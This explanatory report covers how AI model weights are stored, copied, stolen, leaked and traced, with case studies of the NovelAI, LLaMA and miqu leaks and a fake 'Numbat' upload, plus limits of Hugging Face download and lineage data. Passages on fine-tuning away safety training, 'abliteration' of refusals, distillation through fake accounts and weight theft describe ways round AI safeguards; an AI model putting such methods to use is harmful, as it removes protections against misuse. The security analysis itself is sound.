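# Monitoring and controlling access to AI model weights after release or theft

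## What does it mean to hold a copy of a model?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Developers store them in ordinary computer files, and anyone who has a copy, whether published or stolen, can run the model and change it without asking the developer. Some developers publish their weights, while others keep them on guarded servers and sell access to the model over the internet. Monitoring and control therefore matter both to developers who want to know what happened to the weights they published and to developers whose weights were stolen.

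### The file and what it takes to run it

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, passes these through a long series of matrix multiplications, and ends with a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The entries of those matrices are the weights, or parameters. Each one is a decimal number such as 4.5689, as Hugging Face's *Optimizing LLMs for Speed and Memory* explains; Hugging Face is a company that runs a popular public library of models. Developers now mostly train in a 16-bit format, which takes two bytes per number. The size of the file follows directly:

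file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits takes 70 billion × 2 bytes, or 140 gigabytes (GB). At 4 bits, which is half a byte, the same model takes 35 GB. inDepth.dev's *GPU memory, precision, and multi-GPU inference* applies the rule to two common sizes:

| Bits per parameter | Bytes per parameter | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
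|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 28 GB | 280 GB |
| 16 | 2 | 14 GB | 140 GB |
| 8 | 1 | 7 GB | 70 GB |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 GB | 35 GB |

The largest open models are far bigger. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters in a 4-bit format. At half a byte per parameter, that comes to 1.4 terabytes. The actual files total 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The excess is probably the scaling factors that 4-bit formats need, plus some parts of the model stored at higher precision.

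Larger models take longer to steal. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, copying 140 GB takes about 19 minutes, and copying Kimi K3 takes about three and a half hours. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, considered the large size of frontier models an advantage for defenders, because unauthorised copying of terabytes is easier to notice or block. An attacker who can shrink the file before moving it reduces that advantage.

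To run the model, a computer has to load the weights into the fast memory of its graphics processors (GPUs), with extra room for intermediate results. A high-end GPU for home computers has 24 GB, and the H100, a data-centre chip, has 80 GB. The 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs at least two H100s at 16 bits and fits on one at 4 bits. Hugging Face found that a coding model of more than 15 billion parameters took 29.0 GB of memory at 16 bits, 15.2 GB at 8 bits and 9.5 GB at 4 bits, which made it small enough for a home computer. Kimi K3 is too large for that, because the holder has to store all 2.8 trillion parameters even though the model uses only 104 billion of them for any one token. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips as compatible hardware.

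RAND named only two things a thief needs to run stolen weights: computing power and the model's architecture, which is the layout of layers into which the weights fit. Companies find the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights. The thief would run the model at a cost RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens and avoid the cost of training it, reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

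Weights are easier for their owner to protect than the research know-how behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, a discrete digital object that a company can gather on a few secured servers and watch, with know-how, which is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

### Using a model without holding it

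Most people use a model without having a copy of its weights. They type into an app, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the developer's computers run the model and send back the result. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), this arrangement lets the developer monitor usage, limit its rate, detect unusual activity, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards, or discontinue the model. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy.

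In 2026, Anthropic found that people had used its model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the company banned and reported accounts that misused the model and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. If those people had run an open-weight model on their own hardware, its developer could not have banned their accounts or read logs of their use.

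Even when a model is hosted, its developer doesn't fully control who uses it. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by the Financial Times, describes underground markets that sell access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the developer blocks the account. The developer therefore has to keep finding new accounts to block, but each block ends that account's access, and there is no equivalent way to disable a downloaded file.

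The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, sets out a range of access from fully closed models through hosted apps, API access, API access with fine-tuning (further training that changes a model's weights), and downloadable weights to releases that also include training data and code. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the altered weights stay on the developer's machines. The customer has a derivative, a model that descends from another model's weights, but does not hold a copy of its weights, and the developer can still switch it off. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) accordingly treats operational control as ending when the weights are downloaded.

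A host can fix a flaw for all users at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope that holders adopt it. This independence is part of the appeal for users. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) point out in *OML* that the owner of a hosted model can filter inputs, modify outputs or swap the model without the user's consent. They want downloadable models that work well only with the owner's authorisation, but the files that developers publish today generally work without it.

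### How a copy changes

Fine-tuning is the most familiar way to alter a copy. The holder continues training the model on new examples, and each step changes the weights slightly. People do this to adapt a model to legal drafting or a minority language, and also to remove its safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training. It also cites attacks that recovered supposedly erased knowledge after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

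Full fine-tuning produces a new file as large as the old one. An adapter avoids this. It is a small file of add-on weights that the user loads together with the original model. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a widely used method, the original matrix *W* stays as it was and the adapter supplies two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, the two together hold about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. An adapter therefore takes little compute to train and is quick to send, but it does nothing without the model it was trained for. Someone can publish a harmful adapter without distributing the underlying model. Tse and colleagues count LoRA among the tools available to a skilled developer with a single server.

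Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so 4-bit quantisation rounds each weight to one of 16 levels and stores scaling factors that convert the levels back into approximate weights when the model runs. The effect on the model's output is often small. When Hugging Face asked its coding model for a function that converts bytes to gigabytes, the 8-bit version gave the same answer as the original, and the 4-bit version left out one word. The company warns that 4-bit versions can often give different results in practice. Quantisation changes almost every stored number while the model behaves much as before, so comparing files byte by byte will not identify a quantised copy.

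Merging combines several models into one. In its simplest form the holder averages the corresponding weights of two models with the same layout:

$$W_{merged} = \alpha W_1 + (1 - \alpha) W_2$$

Here *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each of the two parent models contributes. Merging needs no training data and little computing power. Holders can also edit weights directly, as in "abliteration", which removes a model's tendency to refuse requests. They can chain these operations too, for example by merging two fine-tuned models, quantising the result and passing it on under a new name.

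People can use a model without its safeguards even if they lack the skill to remove them, because someone else can do it for them. Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and release the result, which ordinary users then download and run.

### Distillation copies behaviour

Distillation means training a new model on another model's outputs. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes how this is usually done to a closed model. The copier sends the model millions of queries through its API, collects the answers into a dataset, and trains a different model to give similar answers. Just Security reports that in February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI had copied Claude this way, collecting more than 16 million exchanges through more than 24,000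 fake accounts.

Distillation does not transfer any weights. The new model can have a different size and architecture, and its weights come from its own training. A company could therefore secure its weight files perfectly and still have its model's capabilities copied through distillation. The relevant controls are those on hosted access (account checks, rate limits, monitoring). A developer can also combine distillation with copying weights, by downloading an open-weight model and training it on a closed model's outputs. The resulting model's weights are derived from the open model, and it has some of the closed model's behaviour.

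### How others come to hold weights

The simplest way to get a copy of a model is through open release, in which the developer uploads the files for anyone to download, usually under a licence. Kimi K3's licence, for example, requires businesses that sell access to models and take in more than $20 million over twelve months to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Such terms are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's licence prohibited. The developer also cannot make a model closed again after releasing it.

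In a gated release, the developer gives the weights only to applicants or customers it has approved, such as researchers with verified credentials. Gating controls who receives the weights from the developer but not what recipients do with them. Some developers therefore let outsiders test a model before giving anyone outside the weights. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, did this with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then broadened access and offered an API, and published the full weights last.

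Weights also leave a developer's own systems when it installs a model on a customer's machines. LB.ua reports that large corporations increasingly want customised models on their own servers instead of renting capacity in the cloud, and that these servers will become targets too. Even with a strong contract, the developer then relies on the customer's security staff to protect the weights.

Weights can also be stolen. RAND's 2024 study identified 38 ways to attack them and defined five levels of security against those attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic are at about the third level or slightly below it, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek summary of a December 2026 Financial Times report that relied on two unnamed sources. At that level a company can repel ordinary attacks but remains exposed to espionage by the most capable states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found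 no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, although RAND had already counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that leaked irreversibly. The absence of confirmed thefts is weak reassurance, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so a victim may not notice the theft, or may notice and choose not to announce it.

Insiders (employees, contractors or partners with authorised access) can copy a model's weights without breaking in. But a company can give that access to fewer people than work with the model. RAND observed that most uses of weights do not require free read access to the whole file, so staff can work through interfaces that resist copying.

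### Possession, descent, use and control

Discussions of "tracking" a model often fail to separate four questions: who has a copy, what people have made from it, who is running it, and whether anyone can stop them.

Possessing a model means only having a copy of its weights file. A download record may show that somebody fetched the file, but not whether they passed on copies or whether anybody ran one. Possession is also separate from descent, which is whether a model was derived from another. A person can hold a quantised merge of two models without having downloaded either one, and may not know which models were merged. To establish descent, an investigator has to examine the model's weights or behaviour.

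Using a copy of a model requires hardware, and who can observe or control that use depends on where the copy runs. A copy that runs offline in a private building sends no signal to its developer, while anyone can probe a public service built on the same copy. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies and do not hold the weights themselves. Soon after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, seven providers were offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. Each could log its own customers' use or cut them off, whether or not Moonshot could. Even the owner of a machine may not know what runs on it. LB.ua describes criminal and state-linked groups that break into companies' cloud servers and install their own AI models at the victim's expense.

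Knowing about a copy does not give a developer control over it. A developer may know which company holds a copy and have no legal or technical means of making it delete the file. Conversely, Hugging Face or the code-hosting site GitHub can take down a model without knowing who has downloaded it. The takedown is a real obstacle for casual users, but people who saved the file earlier or find it on another site can still use it.

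## What happened when restricted weights got out?

Three leaks of restricted weights are well documented: NovelAI's image model in 2022, Meta's first LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model nicknamed "miqu" in 2024. Intruders stole the NovelAI files, while the LLaMA and miqu files almost certainly came from people with legitimate access or someone close to them. No theft of a leading developer's weights has become public since, although in November 2026 an anonymous account offered what it called an unfinished Anthropic model.

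### NovelAI, October 2022

NovelAI, a subscription service run by the American company Anlatan, generates stories and images with AI. Its image generator was a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model. Customers generated images by typing descriptions into the website, but Anlatan did not share the fine-tuned weights outside the company.

That arrangement ended on 6 October 2022, three days after Anlatan launched the image generator, when an intruder got into the company's GitHub account and other code repositories. A copy of Wikipedia's article on NovelAI, hosted at iiab.live, describes the breach as a leak of source code, but the weights were taken too. In a later takedown notice to GitHub, Anlatan complained of a user who was distributing "our model and development code".

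Anlatan wrote in the notice that this was the second time it had caught the same user. It also described the offending pages as providing "links and means" to reach its software. If a page only links to a file hosted elsewhere, GitHub can remove the page but not the file.

The leaked model was easy to reuse because it had essentially the same layout as every other version of Stable Diffusion. Hobbyists could load it into software they already had, fine-tune it, or average it with other models. Many users of image generators believe that a large share of later anime-style models descend from it. Nobody has established the actual share, since people who merge models often do not record which ones they used. Counting images does not help much either, because paying customers could have made them without the leaked model. Users of the Japanese art site Pixiv had posted 2,111 works tagged #NovelAI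 by 13 October.

### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, in late February 2023. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, lists their sizes as 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. At the time, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI offered their newest models only through apps or an API. Meta instead sent the weights to applicants it approved, who could be researchers, government officials or members of civil society.

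About a week later the files were on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) names the poster as "llamanon", who posted links to the smallest and largest models in a discussion thread about chatbots. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that the leak included the whole family of models. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* dates the upload to 3 March and says instructions for downloading the model soon appeared on GitHub. Someone also mocked Meta's application form by proposing a change to the company's GitHub page that added a link to the leaked files.

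The links were for BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which everyone who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others, so there is no central copy to delete. The size of the files wasn't much of an obstacle either. The four models have 118 billion parameters in total, which at 16 bits each comes to 236 GB, or about half an hour's copying over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

The public never learned how llamanon got the files. The most likely source is someone Meta had approved, or a colleague of that person, because Meta had given the weights to no other outsiders. But not every unofficial copy came through 4chan. A developer who posts as shawwn told The Verge, a technology site, that he had downloaded LLaMA from Facebook itself.

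Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called the leak of Meta's model the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public, and reported that 4chan users claimed to be running it on their own machines. *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (Vincent, 2023) reported that several AI researchers downloaded the leak and judged it to be genuine, and that one of them compared it with the version Meta had distributed and found that the two matched. He could make this comparison because many people already had the official files.

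Meta told reporters that some people had tried to circumvent its approval process, and that it would keep releasing models to approved researchers. It also sent takedown notices, including one to GitHub for a page where shawwn offered a tool for downloading the weights, but the torrent kept working.

In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how it had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its policies now that the model was available without restraint (*Hawley Meta LLAMA Letter*, 2023). By then, Meta could not recall the files. The senators contrasted Meta's approach with keeping the model and its software in one place under the developer's control.

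Meta then became more open, publishing Llama 2 in July 2023 with weights that the public could download. VentureBeat reported later that year that Meta had nevertheless promised to secure its unreleased frontier models and to limit access to staff whose jobs required it. OpenAI, by contrast, said in October 2023 that it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with its partner Microsoft, and let everyone else use its most capable models through an API.

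People have disagreed ever since the leak about how much harm it did. Some of those Vincent interviewed feared misuse, while others expected wider access to make AI safer because more people could study it. A Stanford University policy brief, quoted by VentureBeat, argued that the right measure is marginal risk, meaning how much worse off the world is with open weights than with closed models or older technology. It found little evidence of such a risk in 2023. LLaMA was then much weaker than the models developers guard now, so we can infer little about what a leak would do today from the absence of a known catastrophe.

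### Miqu, January 2024

At the end of January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter language model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face without naming its developer, and links to it appeared on 4chan. The Decoder, a German technology site, reported that the model equalled or beat Mixtral, then the strongest open model from the French company Mistral, in most community tests, and that it beat every model except GPT-4 in one benchmark.

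Users began to guess where the model came from. Some read its name as short for "Mistral quantised". According to VentureBeat, some suspected that Mistral had leaked it as a publicity stunt, since the company often released models without announcement, and others suspected an employee or a customer.

Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, explained in a post on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model. Mistral had trained the model from Llama 2, which Meta had published openly, so that it could start work quickly with a few selected customers. It finished the main training on the day it released its first open model, in September 2023, so the weights can have been restricted for about four months at most before the leak.

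A watermark of this kind is a signal that the owner plants in a model to recognise copies later. If Mistral had marked each customer's copy differently, the watermark could have shown whose copy had leaked, but Mensch did not say that Mistral had done this. He knew that the leaker worked for an early-access customer. The watermark could have revealed this, but Mistral had only a few such customers and could have found out by asking them, or the employee might have confessed. The Miqu leak shows that by early 2024 a company was marking models before sharing them, but it is unclear whether the watermark identified anyone.

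Mistral's public reaction was mild. Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution", but did not demand that the files be removed. In the thread that followed, one user called the affair "a big PR win for Mistral". Another, furious, called miqu a stolen model, pointed out that it was an early-access version that might have had serious hidden faults, and argued that people who cheered such leaks would drive companies away from publishing anything.

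People kept using the copies. The uploader had provided only quantised files, which are awkward to train further, so hobbyists converted them back to 16 bits. The converted files worked with ordinary training and merging tools, although the conversion did not restore the precision lost in rounding. Hobbyists then fine-tuned the converted model and merged it into new models, some of which kept "miqu" in their names.

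### No confirmed theft in 2025 or 2026

As of early December 2026, no theft or leak of the weights of a leading developer's closed model during 2025 or 2026 had been publicly confirmed. The Financial Times report on OpenAI's and Anthropic's security levels described how exposed the two companies are, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The Israeli site Ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* noted that the Financial Times had given no evidence that Chinese hackers had taken either company's models.

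Anthropic has also denied having reason to suspect a security incident. In late November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of its weights. *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* (Wright, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay did not follow any security incident or any credible concern about one. Ynet adds that Anthropic moved dozens of employees to security work and tightened the rules for its developers' computers. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), Anthropic responded to the Financial Times report by acknowledging that defending against states would take more investment, while OpenAI pointed to its layers of protection. Amodei's denial is not proof, but it is specific, and he made it less than two weeks after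 Anthropic's shares began trading, when a false statement could have brought legal trouble.

Several AI leaks and thefts reported in 2026 did not involve the weights themselves. On 31 March, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. The leak contained around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files, but not the model's weights, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic blamed human error in packaging a release. *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, combines this leak with Anthropic's complaint that Chinese firms had extracted Claude's abilities through networks of accounts. That method, called distillation, does not copy the weights. In April, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that outsiders had gained unauthorised use of Mythos, a model that Anthropic offers only to selected organisations.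 They could send it requests, but Anthropic still held the weights and could shut them out.

### Numbat, November 2026

The earlier leaks were a problem because anyone could get the file, but with the "Numbat" upload, outsiders could not easily tell whether there had been a leak.

On *numbat*, a Hugging Face page, an account named burner22 offered what it described as a checkpoint of Anthropic's next Mythos-class model, meaning a copy of the weights saved partway through training. The uploader claimed about 14 trillion parameters in a 4-bit format, split into 772 files totaling 7.72 terabytes, and supplied loading code, a training log and an explanation of how Anthropic's evaluation team came to have a compressed copy. The uploader declined to say how they had obtained it.

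Much of this was plausible. At half a byte each, 14 trillion parameters take up 7 terabytes, and the scaling factors of the 4-bit format would add nearly another terabyte, so the claimed size was about right. Hugging Face's counter showed 6.8 trillion parameters, which is probably consistent with 14 trillion because software that packs two 4-bit numbers into each byte leaves about 7 trillion bytes to count.

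burner22's evidence was weaker than it looked. The name "numbat" came from a comment in the leaked Claude Code source that mentioned numbat's upcoming launch, so anyone who had read the code could have used the name. The uploader also stressed that the numbers decoded correctly and the file sizes matched the index, but random numbers saved in the right format would pass both checks.

Running the model would normally be the obvious test, as it was with miqu, but here it was very hard. The page's file table named only the first of the 772 files, and the uploader asked people to be patient while the others arrived. Just holding the complete weights would have taken about 97 H100 chips. The uploader also described the model as unfinished, with none of the later training that makes a chatbot answer questions, so strange output would not have disproved the claim. Researchers also had no official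 copy to compare it with, whereas they had one for LLaMA.

On 3 November the Chinese site iFeng reported in *Anthropic 14万亿参数神级模型泄露！6个月内杀死视频、图像模型* (2026) that a 14-trillion-parameter Anthropic model had leaked, but acknowledged later in the article that nobody had independently verified the weights. A day later, ITHome reported in *连续 2 小时 40 分钟纯代码生成 66 秒动画，Anthropic 新旗舰 Fable 5.5 实测曝光* that researchers had found clear signs that some of the weights were synthetic, and that there was no reliable evidence of a leak.

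The Vietnamese site Kiến Thức reported in *Lộ diện dấu vết hai mô hình AI mới của OpenAI* that the arrays of numbers in the upload could be regenerated from the file names. A random-number generator turns a starting value, such as a name, into a long list of random-looking numbers, and always gives the same list for the same value. Real weights depend on the training data and a vast amount of computation, so nobody can recreate them from a name. Kiến Thức concluded that the upload was fake and probably contained only random numbers. Neither site names the researchers, but anyone who has the files can repeat the test, and a match would be hard to explain unless the numbers had been generated from the names.

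By then many people had tried to get the model. Hugging Face's page shows 5,846 downloads in a month. A more careful forger could have altered the weights of a published model, so that the numbers had the statistical patterns of real training. Investigators would then have had to show that the file was derived from the published model. The same uncertainty could also help a real thief, because people might dismiss the stolen weights as another fake like Numbat until the developer confirmed they were real.

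### What access lists and takedowns achieved

An access list could not have helped NovelAI, which gave its weights to no outsiders and lost them to an intruder. Meta's list kept LLaMA off the public internet for about a week, and Mistral's kept miqu off it for up to four months. Mistral's list lasted longer, as one would expect, because Meta was sending files to strangers who had filled in a form, while Mistral had chosen a few customers who presumably wanted to keep doing business with it. But these cases are too few to show what determines how long a list prevents a leak, and the sample is biased because restricted releases that never leak do not make the news.

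A short list of recipients also makes it easier to find the source of a leak. Mistral could say within days what sort of person had leaked its model, while Meta never publicly named anyone.

The value of a delay depends on what the developer fears. Four months were enough for Mensch to call miqu an old model, and by then Mistral had better ones to sell. A developer that mainly fears competition may be content with that. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, told VentureBeat in 2023 that he spent almost half his time protecting the file with Claude's weights. He said the company worried less about its intellectual property than about the technology reaching criminals, terrorists or hostile states. A model that can help such people can still do so after a better one comes out.

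Takedowns mostly removed pages that directed people to the weights. Anlatan identified a repeat offender on GitHub, and Meta could act against a page that helped people download LLaMA, but neither company could remove copies on private computers or in a torrent.

Takedown notices can also affect people who have done nothing wrong. After the Claude Code leak, Anthropic sent GitHub a notice that took down about 8,100 code repositories, including legitimate copies of code that Anthropic had published. It then withdrew the notice for all but one repository and 96 copies. These figures come from News Anyway's *Inside Anthropic's Race to Contain the Leak of the Code Behind Claude* (2026), which is a weak source because its narrator claims to be Claude and draws on other outlets' reporting. Leaked weights are harder to find than source code, which a hosting site can search for as text, because a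 search for exact copies misses weights that someone has fine-tuned or quantised.

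## Can anyone count the copies and fine-tuned versions of a released model?

Nobody can count the copies of a released model, because people can copy a file without leaving a trace that others can see. Hosting sites do record how often users request a model's files, who has applied for access to restricted models, and which models uploaders say are derived from others. Most of this information comes from Hugging Face. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that the site hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, each containing a model's files and a page describing it.

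### What a download count measures

Hugging Face counts downloads on its own servers. A large model can consist of hundreds of files, so the site counts only requests for a few chosen "query files". The usual one is config.json, a short text file that describes the model's layout. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, every request for a query file counts as a download, even if it asks only for information about the file and not for its contents. A program can therefore add to the count without fetching any weights. The count on the Numbat page, for example, does not show that anyone received the complete files.

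Downloads are counted differently for GGUF, a file format popular with people who run models on their own computers. Each GGUF file counts as a separate download, so a user who copies a whole repository with several quantised versions of one model adds several downloads.

Much of the traffic comes from software that downloads the same model repeatedly. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automated tests kept downloading an old Meta model that hardly anyone used. A more extreme case is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns text into lists of numbers. It had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, according to a news.baeke.info (2026) summary of Hugging Face's August 2026 report. That is more than 7 million downloads a day for a model with about 5,000 likes.

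The download count can also be far too low. A company may download a model once and install it on a thousand servers, or an employee may pass it to a friend on a disk. No fixed factor can convert downloads into a number of holders, because the count can be too high or too low, and the size of the error differs from model to model.

Longpre and colleagues, some of whom work at Hugging Face, used the site's internal logs to remove some of the noise from its download counts. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. That left 851,000 of 1.88 million models, which accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. For some comparisons they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because most of those come from automatic software. Their figures are the best available measure of which models are popular, but someone who downloads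 a model on three different days still counts three times.

Outsiders have to use the public download totals, which can change after the fact. In June 2026 a developer who had been recording them daily noticed that some "all-time" totals were falling. Between 8 and 13 June the total for one of Alibaba's Qwen models fell from 19.7 million to 18.0 million, and the total for DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell by 10.4%. In the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), a Hugging Face employee called this a known issue that the team was working on. A running total should never fall, so either the earlier numbers were too high or the later ones were too low, and the public could not tell which.

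Publishers can see more download data than the public can. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes a dashboard for paying organisations that shows downloads for each repository. According to a reply in the same forum thread, the most expensive plan adds logs of individual requests. A developer with these logs can study who downloaded the files from its own page.

### Access lists for gated models

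A developer can get a partial list of a model's holders by requiring people to request access before they download it. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the site by default approves every request automatically once the user has shared some personal information, and a developer who wants to choose must switch on manual approval. The site grants access only to individuals, not organisations, so one name on the list may represent a company where hundreds of people use the model.

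Hugging Face notes that the developer can download the list and withdraw anyone's access at any time. Withdrawal only stops that person from downloading the files again from that page.

People can also get gated models without appearing on the list. In a 2024 forum thread, *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a user complained of a long wait for Meta's approval to download some Llama models. Another user suggested looking for an ungated copy, such as one from Unsloth, an account that republishes popular models in forms that are easier to run and fine-tune. The list may also include people who were approved but never downloaded anything.

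### The parent field and the Model Atlas

Derivatives are easier to count than copies, because many people who fine-tune a model publish the result and name the original. On Hugging Face, uploaders name the parent model, or several parents for a merge, in the "base_model" field of the model card (the page that describes a model). According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the site works out whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantised version or a merge, unless the uploader has specified this. Many software tools add card metadata automatically when a user uploads a model.

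These declarations can be linked into family trees of models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) describes the tree of Granite 3.1, an IBM language model that had 146 known descendants over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from Granite 3.1, five by fine-tuning and 13 by quantisation. Only two of those eighteen had descendants of their own.

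Bin Adil and Aamir point out that the field is optional and that nobody checks it. An uploader can leave it blank or name the wrong parent model.

Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, measured how much information about models' origins is missing. Their "Model Atlas" is a graph with arrows from each parent model to the models made from it. They drew the arrows using the metadata of 1.3 million models on Hugging Face, then inspected the 800 largest groups of connected models by hand and filled in missing values. In the resulting graph, only about 400,000 of the 1.3 million models had a parent or a child.

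Horwitz and colleagues report that fewer than 30% of models name their parent. They also say that over 60% of the atlas is unknown, mainly because uploaders do not give this information, and Bin Adil and Aamir cite the study for the finding that more than 60% of models document no parent. The figures are compatible, since a share of under 30% with a named parent means that over 70% have none. Applied to the 2.9 million repositories of July 2026, they give two ceilings:

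- if at least 60% name no parent, at most 2.9 million × 0.40 = 1.16 million name one;
- if fewer than 30% name a parent, fewer than 2.9 million × 0.30 = 870,000 do.

Both results assume that uploaders' habits have not changed since the study, but they may have changed. Some blank fields also belong to models trained from scratch, which have no parent to name, rather than to missing derivatives. Nobody knows what share of the blank entries are derivatives.

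The gaps in documentation are probably concentrated among models that few people use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models had a model card in January 2026, while Laufer and colleagues found one for 67% of all 1.86 million models they examined. Even models with cards may be poorly documented. In Laufer and colleagues' data, a derivative's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

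Deleting a model can make its descendants harder to trace, even if they remain online and honestly declare it as their parent. Of the 33,870 parent models that Horwitz and colleagues identified, 1,612 had disappeared from the site. One was the original page of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which 3,038 other models still named as their parent. The researchers restored that entry by hand.

When a model's parent is not recorded, researchers can sometimes infer it by comparing weights, but they need access to the files and can do this only for models that someone has found.

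### How many derivatives do the main families have?

Hugging Face's August 2026 report, which Constellation Research quotes, counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen on the site and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. It put the Qwen figure at 2.6 times Meta's total and 4.7 times that of Meta's Llama models, which implies about 58,000 derivatives for Meta and 32,000 for Llama. People added 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day during the first seven months of 2026.

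Alibaba gave a number twice as large, claiming more than 300,000 derivatives in an emailed statement to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* compared the two sets of figures and found that the download counts also differed. Alibaba claimed 3 billion, while Hugging Face had counted 2.045 billion for the year. Part of the difference may come from activity on ModelScope, Alibaba's own model distribution platform, which Hugging Face cannot track.

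The count also depends on what is counted. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* gives two figures for Qwen in mid-2025, one for models that use it as a base and a much larger one for repositories tagged with its name.

| Date | Counting rule | Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Models on Hugging Face with Qwen as a base | over 113,000 |
| Mid-2025 | Repositories on Hugging Face tagged "Qwen" | over 200,000 |
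| August 2026 | Hugging Face's count of Qwen-based models on its site | 151,448 |
| August 2026 | Alibaba's own claim | over 300,000 |

Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* uses a stricter rule, counting only derivatives with more than five downloads, on the grounds that these are more likely to be meaningful fine-tunes.

Many derivatives are the same model in a different format. The summary on news.baeke.info lists 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, of which the Qwen team published only 54. These conversions make up almost a fifth of the site's total of 151,448, if that total includes all of them. Horwitz and colleagues also found many exact duplicates, created when people download a popular model and upload it again. There are therefore more repositories than distinct models.

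These repackaged versions are a reason for a developer not to rely on its own page's download count. Longpre and colleagues found that, among models created in the year to August 2025, lmstudio-community, an account that repackages other developers' models, had the largest share of downloads at 16.4%, ahead of DeepSeek at 9.6%. Horwitz and colleagues found that half of the models with descendants had fewer downloads than their descendants combined.

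### Licences get lost along the way

A licence could serve as a second record of where a model came from. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on Gemma or a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. If everyone complied, users could recognise a Gemma derivative from that copy even when the field naming its parent model was blank.

Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that 14.98% of the pairs, or about 48,000, had different licences. Most of the changes were to a more permissive licence. Derivatives that replaced the Gemma licence most often used Apache 2.0 or MIT, two standard software licences without Gemma's restrictions on use. Some licence changes are legitimate, but a Gemma derivative that carries only an MIT licence is missing terms that its uploader had agreed to pass on.

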